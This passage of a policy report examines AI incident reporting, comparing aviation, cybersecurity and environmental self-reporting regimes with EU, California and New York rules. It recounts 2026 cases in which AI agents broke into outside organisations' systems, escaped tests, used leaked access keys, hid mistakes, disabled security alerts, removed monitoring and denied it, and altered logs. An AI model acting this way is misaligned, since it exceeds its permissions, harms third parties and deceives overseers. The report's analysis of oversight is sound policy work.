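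The Chinese case is therefore weak evidence that compulsion reduces voluntary reporting, though commentators often cite it as conclusive. It is better evidence of what a government might do with the reports. Microsoft noticed Chinese hacking groups using a larger number of previously unknown flaws in 2022 and called the rule a likely cause, again based on less than a year of data.

### US laws on cyber incidents

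The United States began by offering companies legal protection to encourage them to share information about cyberattacks, without requiring them to do so. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, nobody can sue a company for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, with the government or other companies in the way the act prescribes. Regulators cannot use this information to take action against the company's lawful activities. The act does not protect a company from lawsuits over the breach itself.

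The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated exchange fell by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022, even though the act protected companies from lawsuits throughout that period. Much of the fall occurred because one major contributor stopped sending data, and a raw count is a crude measure because some indicators are far more useful than others. Still, companies evidently need some reason to share information besides legal protection.

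The protections lapsed on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to renew them. A stopgap funding law restored them on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. A drop in sharing during the gap would not necessarily show how much companies valued the protections, because the gap coincided with a government shutdown that sent home many of the officials who would have received the information.

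Congress made incident reporting mandatory with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend themselves and does not fine them.

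CIRCIA treats companies much better if they report incidents than if they stay silent. Regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they got only from a report, and plaintiffs cannot use the report as evidence in court. If a company fails to report, the agency can ask questions and then issue a subpoena. The protections for reports do not cover information obtained by subpoena, which the agency may pass to prosecutors and regulators.

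The duty begins only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency's 2024 proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and many of them objected to its breadth. In 2025 the agency postponed the planned final rule from October 2025 to May 2026, so nobody has yet been able to compare reporting before and after the rule.

### Confessions to the environmental regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both punishes polluters and receives companies' reports of their own violations. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, a company that discovers its own violation can avoid most of the fine if it tells the EPA within 21 days of the discovery and corrects the problem, normally within 60. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA waives the entire part of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. Otherwise, it waives 75 per cent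 of that part. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations that the company found through monitoring the law already required, so companies benefit only from disclosing violations that the EPA might not otherwise have learned about.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel combined records of self-disclosures with the EPA's enforcement records to study which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both findings fit the economic theory, which predicts more self-reporting when staying silent is risky and disclosing brings little penalty.

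The inference is weakened because the EPA tends to inspect facilities where it expects violations, and a facility with more violations has more to disclose. Managers may also learn from an inspection about rules they did not know they were breaking. The study can adjust for a facility's record and industry, but not for everything an experienced inspector might notice.

More self-reporting does little good if companies report violations and then keep committing them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities which reported their own violations later complied better and improved their environmental performance. The EPA in turn shifted its enforcement effort away from these facilities. This makes the compliance finding harder to interpret, since inspectors find fewer violations where they look less often, but the improvement in environmental performance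 does not depend on what inspectors find.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) covers facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies that promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record were also less likely to follow through. A regulator that obtains a report by threatening a particular company may therefore get the report but no effort to improve.

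The violations that companies disclosed were mostly minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared them with violations that the EPA detected on its own, and found that the disclosures more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have withheld their worst violations, or their audits may have been better at finding missing forms than leaks.

### How far the cases apply to frontier AI

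| Case | Was reporting compulsory? | Were reporters protected? | Was the recipient the enforcer? | What happened to reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation (ASRS) | No | Yes, from most fines and suspensions | No | None in six months under the FAA, then about 400 a month under NASA |
| Danish aviation, from 2001 | Yes | Yes, from prosecution, discipline and publicity | Yes, but it could not use reports to prosecute reporters | Pilots' reports up by more than 75 per cent; controllers' reports of aircraft too close together roughly tripled |
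| Chinese rule on software flaws, from 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | No clear effect on reports to foreign companies |
| US cyber information sharing, from 2015 | No | Yes, from lawsuits over sharing | No | Indicators down by more than 90 per cent from 2020 to 2022 |
| US cyber incidents (CIRCIA) | Yes, once the final rule takes effect | Yes, unless the agency needs a subpoena | No, but it can refer subpoenaed facts to enforcers | Too early to tell |
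| US environmental Audit Policy | No | Partly, through lower fines | Yes | More from facilities that had recently faced enforcement, mostly about minor violations |

Aviation differs from frontier AI most importantly in the number of possible reporters. Denmark alone had more than 6,000 aviation licence holders, while the European Commission's security requests of August 2026 went to about 10 companies. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity by removing the name and flight number because there are tens of thousands of pilots, but removing such details would seldom conceal an AI developer's identity. The report itself would have to be kept secret, which would leave less to share with other developers.

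Small numbers also make effects hard to measure. Qihoo's withdrawal looked at first like a change in the behaviour of a whole country's researchers. Similarly, if one large AI developer began disclosing more or less for an unrelated reason, such as hiring a new general counsel, the total would change, and nobody could separate that change from the effect of a law.

On the other hand, a regulator can watch 10 companies far more closely than the EPA can watch thousands of factories. Short and Toffel's results suggest that closer scrutiny would encourage reporting, if the regulator has enough staff who know what to look for. Without such scrutiny, an AI developer has less reason to fear discovery than a Danish air traffic controller, because nobody outside the company may see an incident on its servers.

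Aviation reports usually come from individuals worried about their licences, and a promise not to suspend a licence removes most of the risk of reporting. An AI developer risks lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, and no regulator can remove those risks. Its staff are in a position closer to a pilot's, but the AI laws place the duty to report on the company. The environmental and cybersecurity cases, in which companies do the reporting, are therefore better guides, although aviation's numbers are more impressive.

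Reports about AI could also do harm if they leaked. Scott and colleagues note that a report of a cyber incident usually reveals less than a report of an unrepaired flaw, since an attacker has already used whatever it describes. But a report of an AI incident can also reveal an unrepaired flaw. A full account of how an agent escaped a test environment, for example, may describe a weakness that other developers have not yet fixed, and a developer might reasonably hesitate to send it to an office that shares reports widely.

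## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

In 2026 victims, researchers, journalists and developers revealed that AI agents had broken into or misused other organisations' systems. None of the cases below became public through a compulsory report. Companies file such reports in confidence, so the reports can alert officials but not the public.

The table covers the cases with the best-documented dates. The delay runs from the day the developer knew what its agents had done to the day it told the public.

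| Affected systems | Developer | When | Developer knew | First to make it public | Delay | Was an authority told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public file-hosting sites | OpenAI | October 2025, January and April 2026 | No date given | OpenAI, 16 September | Unknown, but about 5 to 11 months after the events | No report known; no clear duty |
| Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic | From April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 6 days | The Commission, before publication; duty under the AI Act uncertain |
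| RubyGems | OpenAI | May | No date given | Outside researchers, 11 September | Unknown, but over 3 months after the events | The AI Office knew, but OpenAI filed no formal report; duty doubtful |
| DseWiki | OpenAI | From May | Probably by 21 June | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 76 days | Accounts conflict; duty doubtful |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 1 day | The Commission, by 21 July; duty under the AI Act uncertain |

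Other cases have less precise dates. Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI also reported that its agents had hacked or meddled with US government websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

### When a company knows

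When Hugging Face announced its breach, neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

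One day is a very short delay, but part of the company had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The delay would be about eight weeks if counted from late May. That count is unfair in one respect, because nobody had attacked Hugging Face in May, but an outsider could have learned something useful from the May events alone.

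The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice start when a provider becomes aware of an incident. In a large company, one team can know about an incident while the people who file reports do not, so a dispute over a late report could depend on whose awareness counts.

The best evidence of what OpenAI knew in the wiki case comes from the wiki's own records. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's San Francisco network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June. It also reports that the agents stopped editing the next day, although other summaries of the same research report that the edits continued until 2 July. Somebody at OpenAI had probably found the problem by then. OpenAI confirmed the case 76 days later. Its leaders may have learned of it only partway through that period,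 since Reuters reported that they had known for some weeks and had kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face intrusion.

The wiki keeps a public history of its edits, so the researchers could investigate it without OpenAI's help. A moderator had noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from that history. Some agents left messages only on OpenAI's own servers, where nobody outside the company could have found them.

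### Disclosures that led to others

OpenAI's announcement of an incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and identified three intrusions the next day, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. It had checked 141,006 test runs, about 47,000 for each intrusion.

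Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic also missed them at first, and admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and test transcripts. The earliest intrusion happened in April, so at least 12 weeks passed before anyone spotted it.

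A legal duty to report would have made little difference during those weeks, because Anthropic did not know it had anything to report. Once it had looked, it quickly disclosed the intrusions, although nobody outside the company knew of them and it was unclear whether the AI Act required a report. This is the best example from 2026 of a developer volunteering bad news. But Anthropic might not have looked that week if OpenAI had kept quiet, and OpenAI had gone public only after its victim did.

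Other developers may have had incidents that they missed or kept to themselves. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, suspected as much in ARY News' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026). The table includes only disclosed incidents, so it cannot be used to test his suspicion. It is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI has more incidents than its competitors. OpenAI has the most entries, but outside researchers exposed two of them, and others are there because OpenAI chose to publish older cases.

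### OpenAI's missing standard

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki case on 5 September, it said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment incidents. It wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing them (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*).

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it had treated the case as research. It had traditionally described misalignment in research publications, such as the reports that accompany new models, and the activity resembled behaviour it had already described there. The Hugging Face intrusion had compromised two companies' security, so OpenAI followed its usual procedure for security incidents and disclosed it a day after making the connection.

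This explanation fits the dates. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the intrusions into other companies within a week of recognising them, while OpenAI took months to disclose behaviour that it regarded as a research finding. But a company could also call behaviour a research finding to justify a silence that it wants for other reasons. Reuters' account of leaders busy with another scandal suggests one such reason, and both explanations could be true. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

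The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed one reporting standard, the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI was therefore wrong to suggest that no rules existed, though it was right that the rules did not clearly cover an event like this one.

### What OpenAI has promised to publish

OpenAI filled the gap for itself on 16 September by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework covers behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits during training, testing or use by customers, but it does not commit the company to publishing every odd answer a model gives.

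Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it, and an employee whom they overrule can appeal to senior leadership. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
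- Cases that need a larger investigation, usually complex ones involving third parties, take longer.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the slowest track has no fixed timetable. OpenAI may publish an early notice while it is still investigating, but legal or security obligations can hold back the details. Each report is meant to explain what happened, what harm it did, how the company discovered it and what the company will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

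The framework covers incidents that the law does not, as the six reports that came with it show. In one, a model hid its mistakes during training. In another, a model that had been asked for company earnings used access keys that strangers had accidentally left online, and then invented the figures anyway. In a third, agents put a workbook on a public file-sharing site, although they had been told to use only local files. None of these cases caused harm on the scale that the EU's or California's definitions require. OpenAI described the set as an initial selection, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often its models misbehave.

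The framework differs from the legal duties in other ways too:

| | OpenAI's framework | EU and state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public | A government office, in confidence |
| Harm required | None | Usually death, injury or other serious harm |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Covered by the states; uncertain in the EU |
| Fastest deadline | For the simplest cases | For the most dangerous cases |
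| Penalty for silence | None of its own | Fines |

Under the framework, a victim may wait longest for notice. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face intrusion on the slowest track, which has no deadline, whereas the EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A short deadline for a first notice seems feasible, even though complex cases take longer to explain. OpenAI disclosed its part in that intrusion in a day, and Anthropic needed four business days for a case with three victims.

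A public report also lets other developers check their own logs, as Anthropic did in July, and lets researchers compare OpenAI's account with their own evidence. The Commission's and the states' offices can pass on lessons from confidential reports, but their confidentiality rules limit the detail they can include.

OpenAI could drop the framework without breaking SB 53 or the AI Act, as long as it kept reporting what those laws require. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. That document is harder to abandon because California can penalise a large developer that breaks the safety framework it has published under SB 53.

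The new framework's early results look promising. On 3 October an agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, and on 6 October another removed a monitoring system and then denied it. OpenAI published both cases around 20 October, roughly two weeks later, whereas similar reports had previously taken months. But neither case affected an outside organisation, which made them an easy test. It is not yet clear whether the framework would bring out a case like the wiki, where an outsider had something to complain about.

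### Promises by other companies

Other developers have less specific commitments. SB 53 requires every large developer to describe in its safety framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but those plans do not have to cover the harmless misbehaviour described in OpenAI's six reports. Anthropic's July disclosure resulted from a special review and was not made on a published timetable.

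OpenAI hopes other companies will adopt its approach, and plans to develop more objective criteria with them and with outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also preparing a way to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. A shared standard could reduce the disadvantage that companies now face when they disclose more than their competitors.

### Before and after August 2026

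The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, in the middle of these events. The timing of disclosures is weak evidence of whether the prospect of fines made companies more open. OpenAI published far more in September than in July, but the two fastest disclosures came in July, and OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki for another five weeks after the Commission gained the power.

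There are too few cases, and most come from OpenAI, whose batch of six reports outnumbers all the entries in the table.

The models and the tools for monitoring them also changed. More capable agents may find more ways out of a test, which would produce more incidents to disclose. OpenAI improved its monitoring after July to catch more of the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it could have found more incidents in September even if its agents had behaved as before.

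Several pressures besides EU regulation could each have made a company more open, or its lawyers more cautious. Within a week in September, outside researchers exposed both the wiki and the RubyGems cases. Fifteen US states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion be preserved, and California's attorney general was investigating it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

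Most of the incidents that became public in September had happened before August 2026, so a comparison of the periods before and after August depends on whether one counts incidents by when they happened or when they were disclosed. The duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, and only the threat of a fine was new. OpenAI also published its September reports, while the AI Act requires reports to the AI Office, so a rise in one kind of report need not mean a rise in the other.

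The Commission can make a better comparison than outsiders can because it knows when each confidential report arrived and can ask when the company first knew of the incident and whether a journalist had already called. With this information for several companies over a few years, it could see whether providers had begun to report incidents before outsiders forced them to.

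## Ways to combine confidential help with enforcement

Before a company tells a public body about an incident, its lawyers will ask whether that body can punish the company. In the EU, the body that receives the report can. In California and New York, the office that receives the report cannot fine the company over the incident, but it can pass the report to an attorney general who can sue.

### Who receives reports and who can punish

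| | European Union | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can penalise a missing report | The Commission, which includes the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Penalties the recipient can impose itself | All fines on providers of general-purpose models | None | Only for missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid contributions to its costs |
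| Can the enforcer see the report? | Yes, it already has it | Yes, if the office shares it | Yes, and the office must consider sharing it |

None of the three laws prevents the enforcer from using a report as evidence against the company that wrote it. The European Commission's procedural rules protect some confidential material from disclosure but let the Commission use whatever is "necessary to prove an infringement".

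According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 had the attorney general both run the reporting system and enforce the law. Lawmakers moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the two roles are still only weakly separated. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* lets that office send reports to "appropriate state agencies", which surely include the attorney general, the only official who can sue under the act. The office must weigh certain risks before it shares a report, but they do not include the risk that developers will stop being frank.

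The first version of New York's act also sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The final act sends them to the new office instead. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the office decide whether to share them, so the office could announce that it will normally keep some kinds of report to itself. It could not promise this for every report, because it has to consider sharing each one with the attorney general.

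### Wei and Heim's framework

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who submits and receives reports, what type of incident the reports cover, how far the danger has developed, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. The goal influences most of the other choices.

| Choice | If the goal is learning | If the goal is accountability |
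|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Usually a body that does not regulate the reporter | Usually a regulator |
| Stage of danger | Near misses and underlying flaws as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Compulsion | Usually voluntary | Often compulsory for companies |
| Identity | Confidential, or known but with protections | Known for companies; outsiders may stay anonymous |
| Next step | Analysis and sharing of lessons | Audits, corrective orders or penalties |

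The type of incident matters because details that help developers learn from a safety failure can also help attackers if they reveal a security flaw. When an agent escapes, the incident often involves both a safety failure and a security flaw.

The EU and the two states mostly follow the accountability column. A government that also wants to learn from incidents may need a second system. Wei and Heim do not calculate whether incident reporting is worth its cost for AI, and they doubt that aviation's voluntary system would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete over technical secrets and have almost no unions to help run a scheme. Close cooperation could also make the public body too friendly with the industry.

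### A separate response centre

A response centre with no power to punish would help developers contain incidents and warn others at risk, as CERT/CC does for software flaws. A House bill would create something similar by placing a voluntary reporting programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate AI companies.

Companies have less to fear from such a body. It may also be more eager to hear bad news, since a regulator may not want to collect reports that reflect badly on its own supervision.

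But companies will not send reports to a neutral recipient if they see no benefit in doing so. The US railway regulator copied aviation's reporting system and had NASA run it too. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective. A centre for frontier AI would have perhaps ten potential members, so it would miss a lot of information if even two stayed away.

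A new centre also adds one more body for companies to notify. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies already impose at least 45 reporting requirements. The Coast Guard's National Response Center reduces the burden of reporting environmental spills and railway accidents by taking one report and routing it to the right agencies. An AI centre could not route reports automatically without giving regulators what companies had told it in confidence. It could instead help companies prepare their official reports, which the companies would send themselves.

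### A bar on using reports as evidence

An evidence bar stops prosecutors or plaintiffs from using a report to prove their case. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order disclosure of the reports. Doctors may not act as they say they would, and companies may respond less strongly, but both fear that their reports will be used against them.

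It is difficult to decide how far the bar should extend. If it covers only the document, an enforcer can use the report to work out which underlying logs to demand. But a company could shield all its embarrassing logs from enforcement by attaching them to the report if the bar covers every fact in it.

A workable compromise is to protect the report and the messages written to prepare it, but not records that existed independently of it. The law could also forbid the enforcer from reading the report until it has its own evidence. That would protect companies better, but it works only if different bodies receive the report and enforce the law, so the EU would first have to separate these roles.

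An evidence bar also has borders. California could bind its own officials, but not the European Commission.

### A safe harbour for prompt reports

Unlike an evidence bar, a safe harbour helps the company even if the enforcer can prove a violation from other evidence, and it rewards coming forward quickly.

The value of a discount depends on the size of the penalty. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, a 75 per cent discount on the EU's maximum fine would be worth €225 million. The same discount on California's maximum penalty would be worth $750,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. It would have been worth more before lawmakers cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's list of amendments.

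The Commission may not need new legislation to offer lower fines for prompt and complete reports. Article 101 caps fines but lets the Commission set the amount of each one, so it could publish such a policy. The Commission already waives the fine for the first company to confess to a secret cartel.

Governments usually want to reward only companies that report before anyone else finds out. Applied strictly, that condition would have excluded OpenAI in July 2026, because Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A fairer rule would measure promptness from when the company learns of its role, but the company controls most of the evidence about when that happened and has a reason to be vague.

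Victims can still sue even if a fine is discounted. The version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate preserves existing remedies, so a firm could still bring an ordinary claim if an AI agent entered its systems.

### Compulsory reports of grave events, voluntary reports of near misses

A government can require reports of the most dangerous incidents and invite voluntary reports of minor incidents and near misses, which offer the most to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a duty to report only serious harm will miss nearly all of them. Wei and Heim also describe a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

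The line between the two categories is the weak point, because companies can exploit vague wording. When the US road-safety regulator demanded documents about defects, some carmakers denied that the faults were defects or were related to safety, though one later recalled its cars for the same fault.

Precise wording can also leave gaps. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the gap.

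An AI developer faces a similar choice when a model deceives its monitors but harms nobody. If the developer treats the event as a near miss and tells only the response centre, a regulator may later decide that it should have received a report too, and that the deadline has passed. A law could let a prompt, honest report to the centre suspend that deadline. The developer would keep a dated receipt, as pilots do, and show it to the regulator only if a dispute arose. It would still have to file an official report once the regulator ruled that the event required one.

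### Anonymised publication

The states' yearly summaries will be a poor way to warn other developers, who might not read about a California incident from late January 2027 until the 2028 summary. Neither state's act lists other developers among those the office may share a report with.

There are so few developers that the details of an incident could identify one even if its name were removed. A response centre would therefore protect developers better by publishing only the lesson from an incident. For example, the advice "Check whether test agents can reach the internet through your software-download server" would be useful to every developer without identifying the one involved. Wei and Heim describe a similar practice in layered reporting systems, where local bodies keep the details and pass only generally useful information upwards.

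The centre would still have to hold back a lesson that revealed an unrepaired flaw. Customers also could not tell from an anonymous lesson which developer had the accident. If lawmakers want customers to be able to choose a safer company, they need a separate rule that makes each developer publish its accidents under its own name.

### A duty to pass on imminent danger

A centre that promised absolute secrecy could know that an agent was inside a hospital's network while the hospital did not. The states' 24-hour duty to warn applies to the developer, so a centre would have no such duty unless lawmakers created one.

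If the centre had to pass on anything that might become dangerous, companies would assume that everything they told it would reach the authorities, but a duty that applied only after someone was hurt would come too late. "A likely death or serious injury that the recipient could help to prevent" is a reasonable trigger between the two, though staff would still have to judge quickly, and with incomplete facts, what is likely.

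Who receives a warning matters as much as what triggers it. To protect patients, the hospital needs to know which machines to disconnect. It may not need to know who made the agent, and the attorney general does not need to know that night. A duty to warn those who can stop the harm, and to tell them only what they need to know, would therefore damage trust in the centre less than a general duty to notify the government.

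### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how the two channels would work together. In 2027, a large developer sells its models in New York, California and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice. At midnight, an engineer finds that agents in an internal hacking test have entered another firm's systems and altered their own logs to hide it. Nobody is hurt. Because the agents altered their logs, this is arguably a critical safety incident. Otherwise, the company would not have to report it to either state.

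A response centre exists, but no statute protects its records.

| Time since midnight | What the company tells the centre | What it owes the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | How the agents got in, which accounts they used and how to detect them; it asks for help in reaching the victim | Nothing yet |
| 24 hours | Whether the agents have stopped, and any sign that other firms are affected | A warning to the police or another suitable body, but only if life is at risk |
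| 72 hours | Its best guess at the cause, with extracts from the logs | New York: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use |
| 5 days | Whether the repair works | AI Office: a first report on the harm, the chain of events, the evidence and the response |
| 15 days | Earlier near misses that now look like warnings | California: the same four items as New York |

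The centre receives the most useful information on the first night, when the company knows little and has had no time to choose its words. The official reports come later, and only the AI Office is entitled to the root-cause analysis that act legal describes.

On the first day, the firewall separating the centre's records from the enforcers is easy to maintain because no enforcer knows of the incident. By the fourth day, New York's office may have sent the company's report to the attorney general. That does not breach the firewall, since the company wrote the report for officials and expected them to share it.

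Now suppose the company misses New York's deadline. It reports on the eighth day and says it understood the altered logs only on the sixth, which would make the report timely. But the centre's note of the first call, at 00:40, records the engineer describing those logs. The attorney general suspects the company is lying and serves a subpoena on the centre.

The firewall fails here because a promise of confidentiality does not by itself defeat a subpoena, though the centre can ask a judge to narrow the demand. A court may well order the centre to produce the note, which shows when the company knew. The attorney general then wins a case worth at most $1 million for a first violation, and other developers learn to consult their lawyers before contacting the centre.

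If a statute barred enforcers from the centre's records, the attorney general could not get the note from the centre. The attorney general could still expose the company's lie by questioning the engineer under oath and demanding the company's internal messages from that night, which existed regardless of the call, but the case would take longer. The statute would also have to cover the company's own copies of what it sent to the centre, because otherwise the attorney general could ask the company for them.

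Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from the provider of a model, so it does not cover a separate centre that holds developers' reports. If the centre voluntarily gave the Commission its file to help with a case, the accused company's outside lawyers could see the documents, including any reports from other developers. The Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm, but only in exceptional circumstances.

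The firm that suffered the intrusion might also sue and ask the court for the centre's records. The states' exemptions from public-records law would not protect those records, because they cover requests from the public rather than court orders.

A centre can limit the damage by keeping fewer records. It could delete names and call notes on a fixed schedule once the incident is over, much as NASA destroys pilots' original reports. It could not start deleting after a subpoena arrived. Scheduled deletion would also make it harder to notice that the same company kept having the same accident.

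### Whether protection shields negligence

Critics can object that this confidentiality protects careless companies. A developer could run hacking agents without proper monitoring, report promptly when they escaped, receive its discount and continue as before. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep dangerous defects from the public. They also cite evidence that reporting to enforcers can prevent harm. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average where companies had to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general, possibly because companies became more careful.

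A well-drafted protection covers the report but not the conduct it describes, which can still be punished. Enforcers can still get evidence from the logs, the staff and the victim's own records. Lawmakers can also exclude deliberate violations, false reports and repeated failures from any reduction in penalties.

The strength of that reply depends on whether the authorities would have found out anyway. If an agent nearly escapes and nobody outside the company could have noticed, the government gains information it would otherwise never have had, and gives up only a penalty it could not have imposed. If the agent has broken into another firm, the victim may well discover the attack, and a generous discount would then reward the developer for telling officials what they were about to learn. The case for strong protection is therefore good for near misses but much weaker for serious harm.

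Repeated near misses are harder to handle, because a centre might be the only body to know that one developer's agents had escaped three times in a year for the same reason. The centre could be allowed to tell the regulator after the third report, if companies knew the rule in advance. Some companies would then stop reporting after the second escape. The centre could reduce that temptation by counting only failures that the company had not tried to fix.
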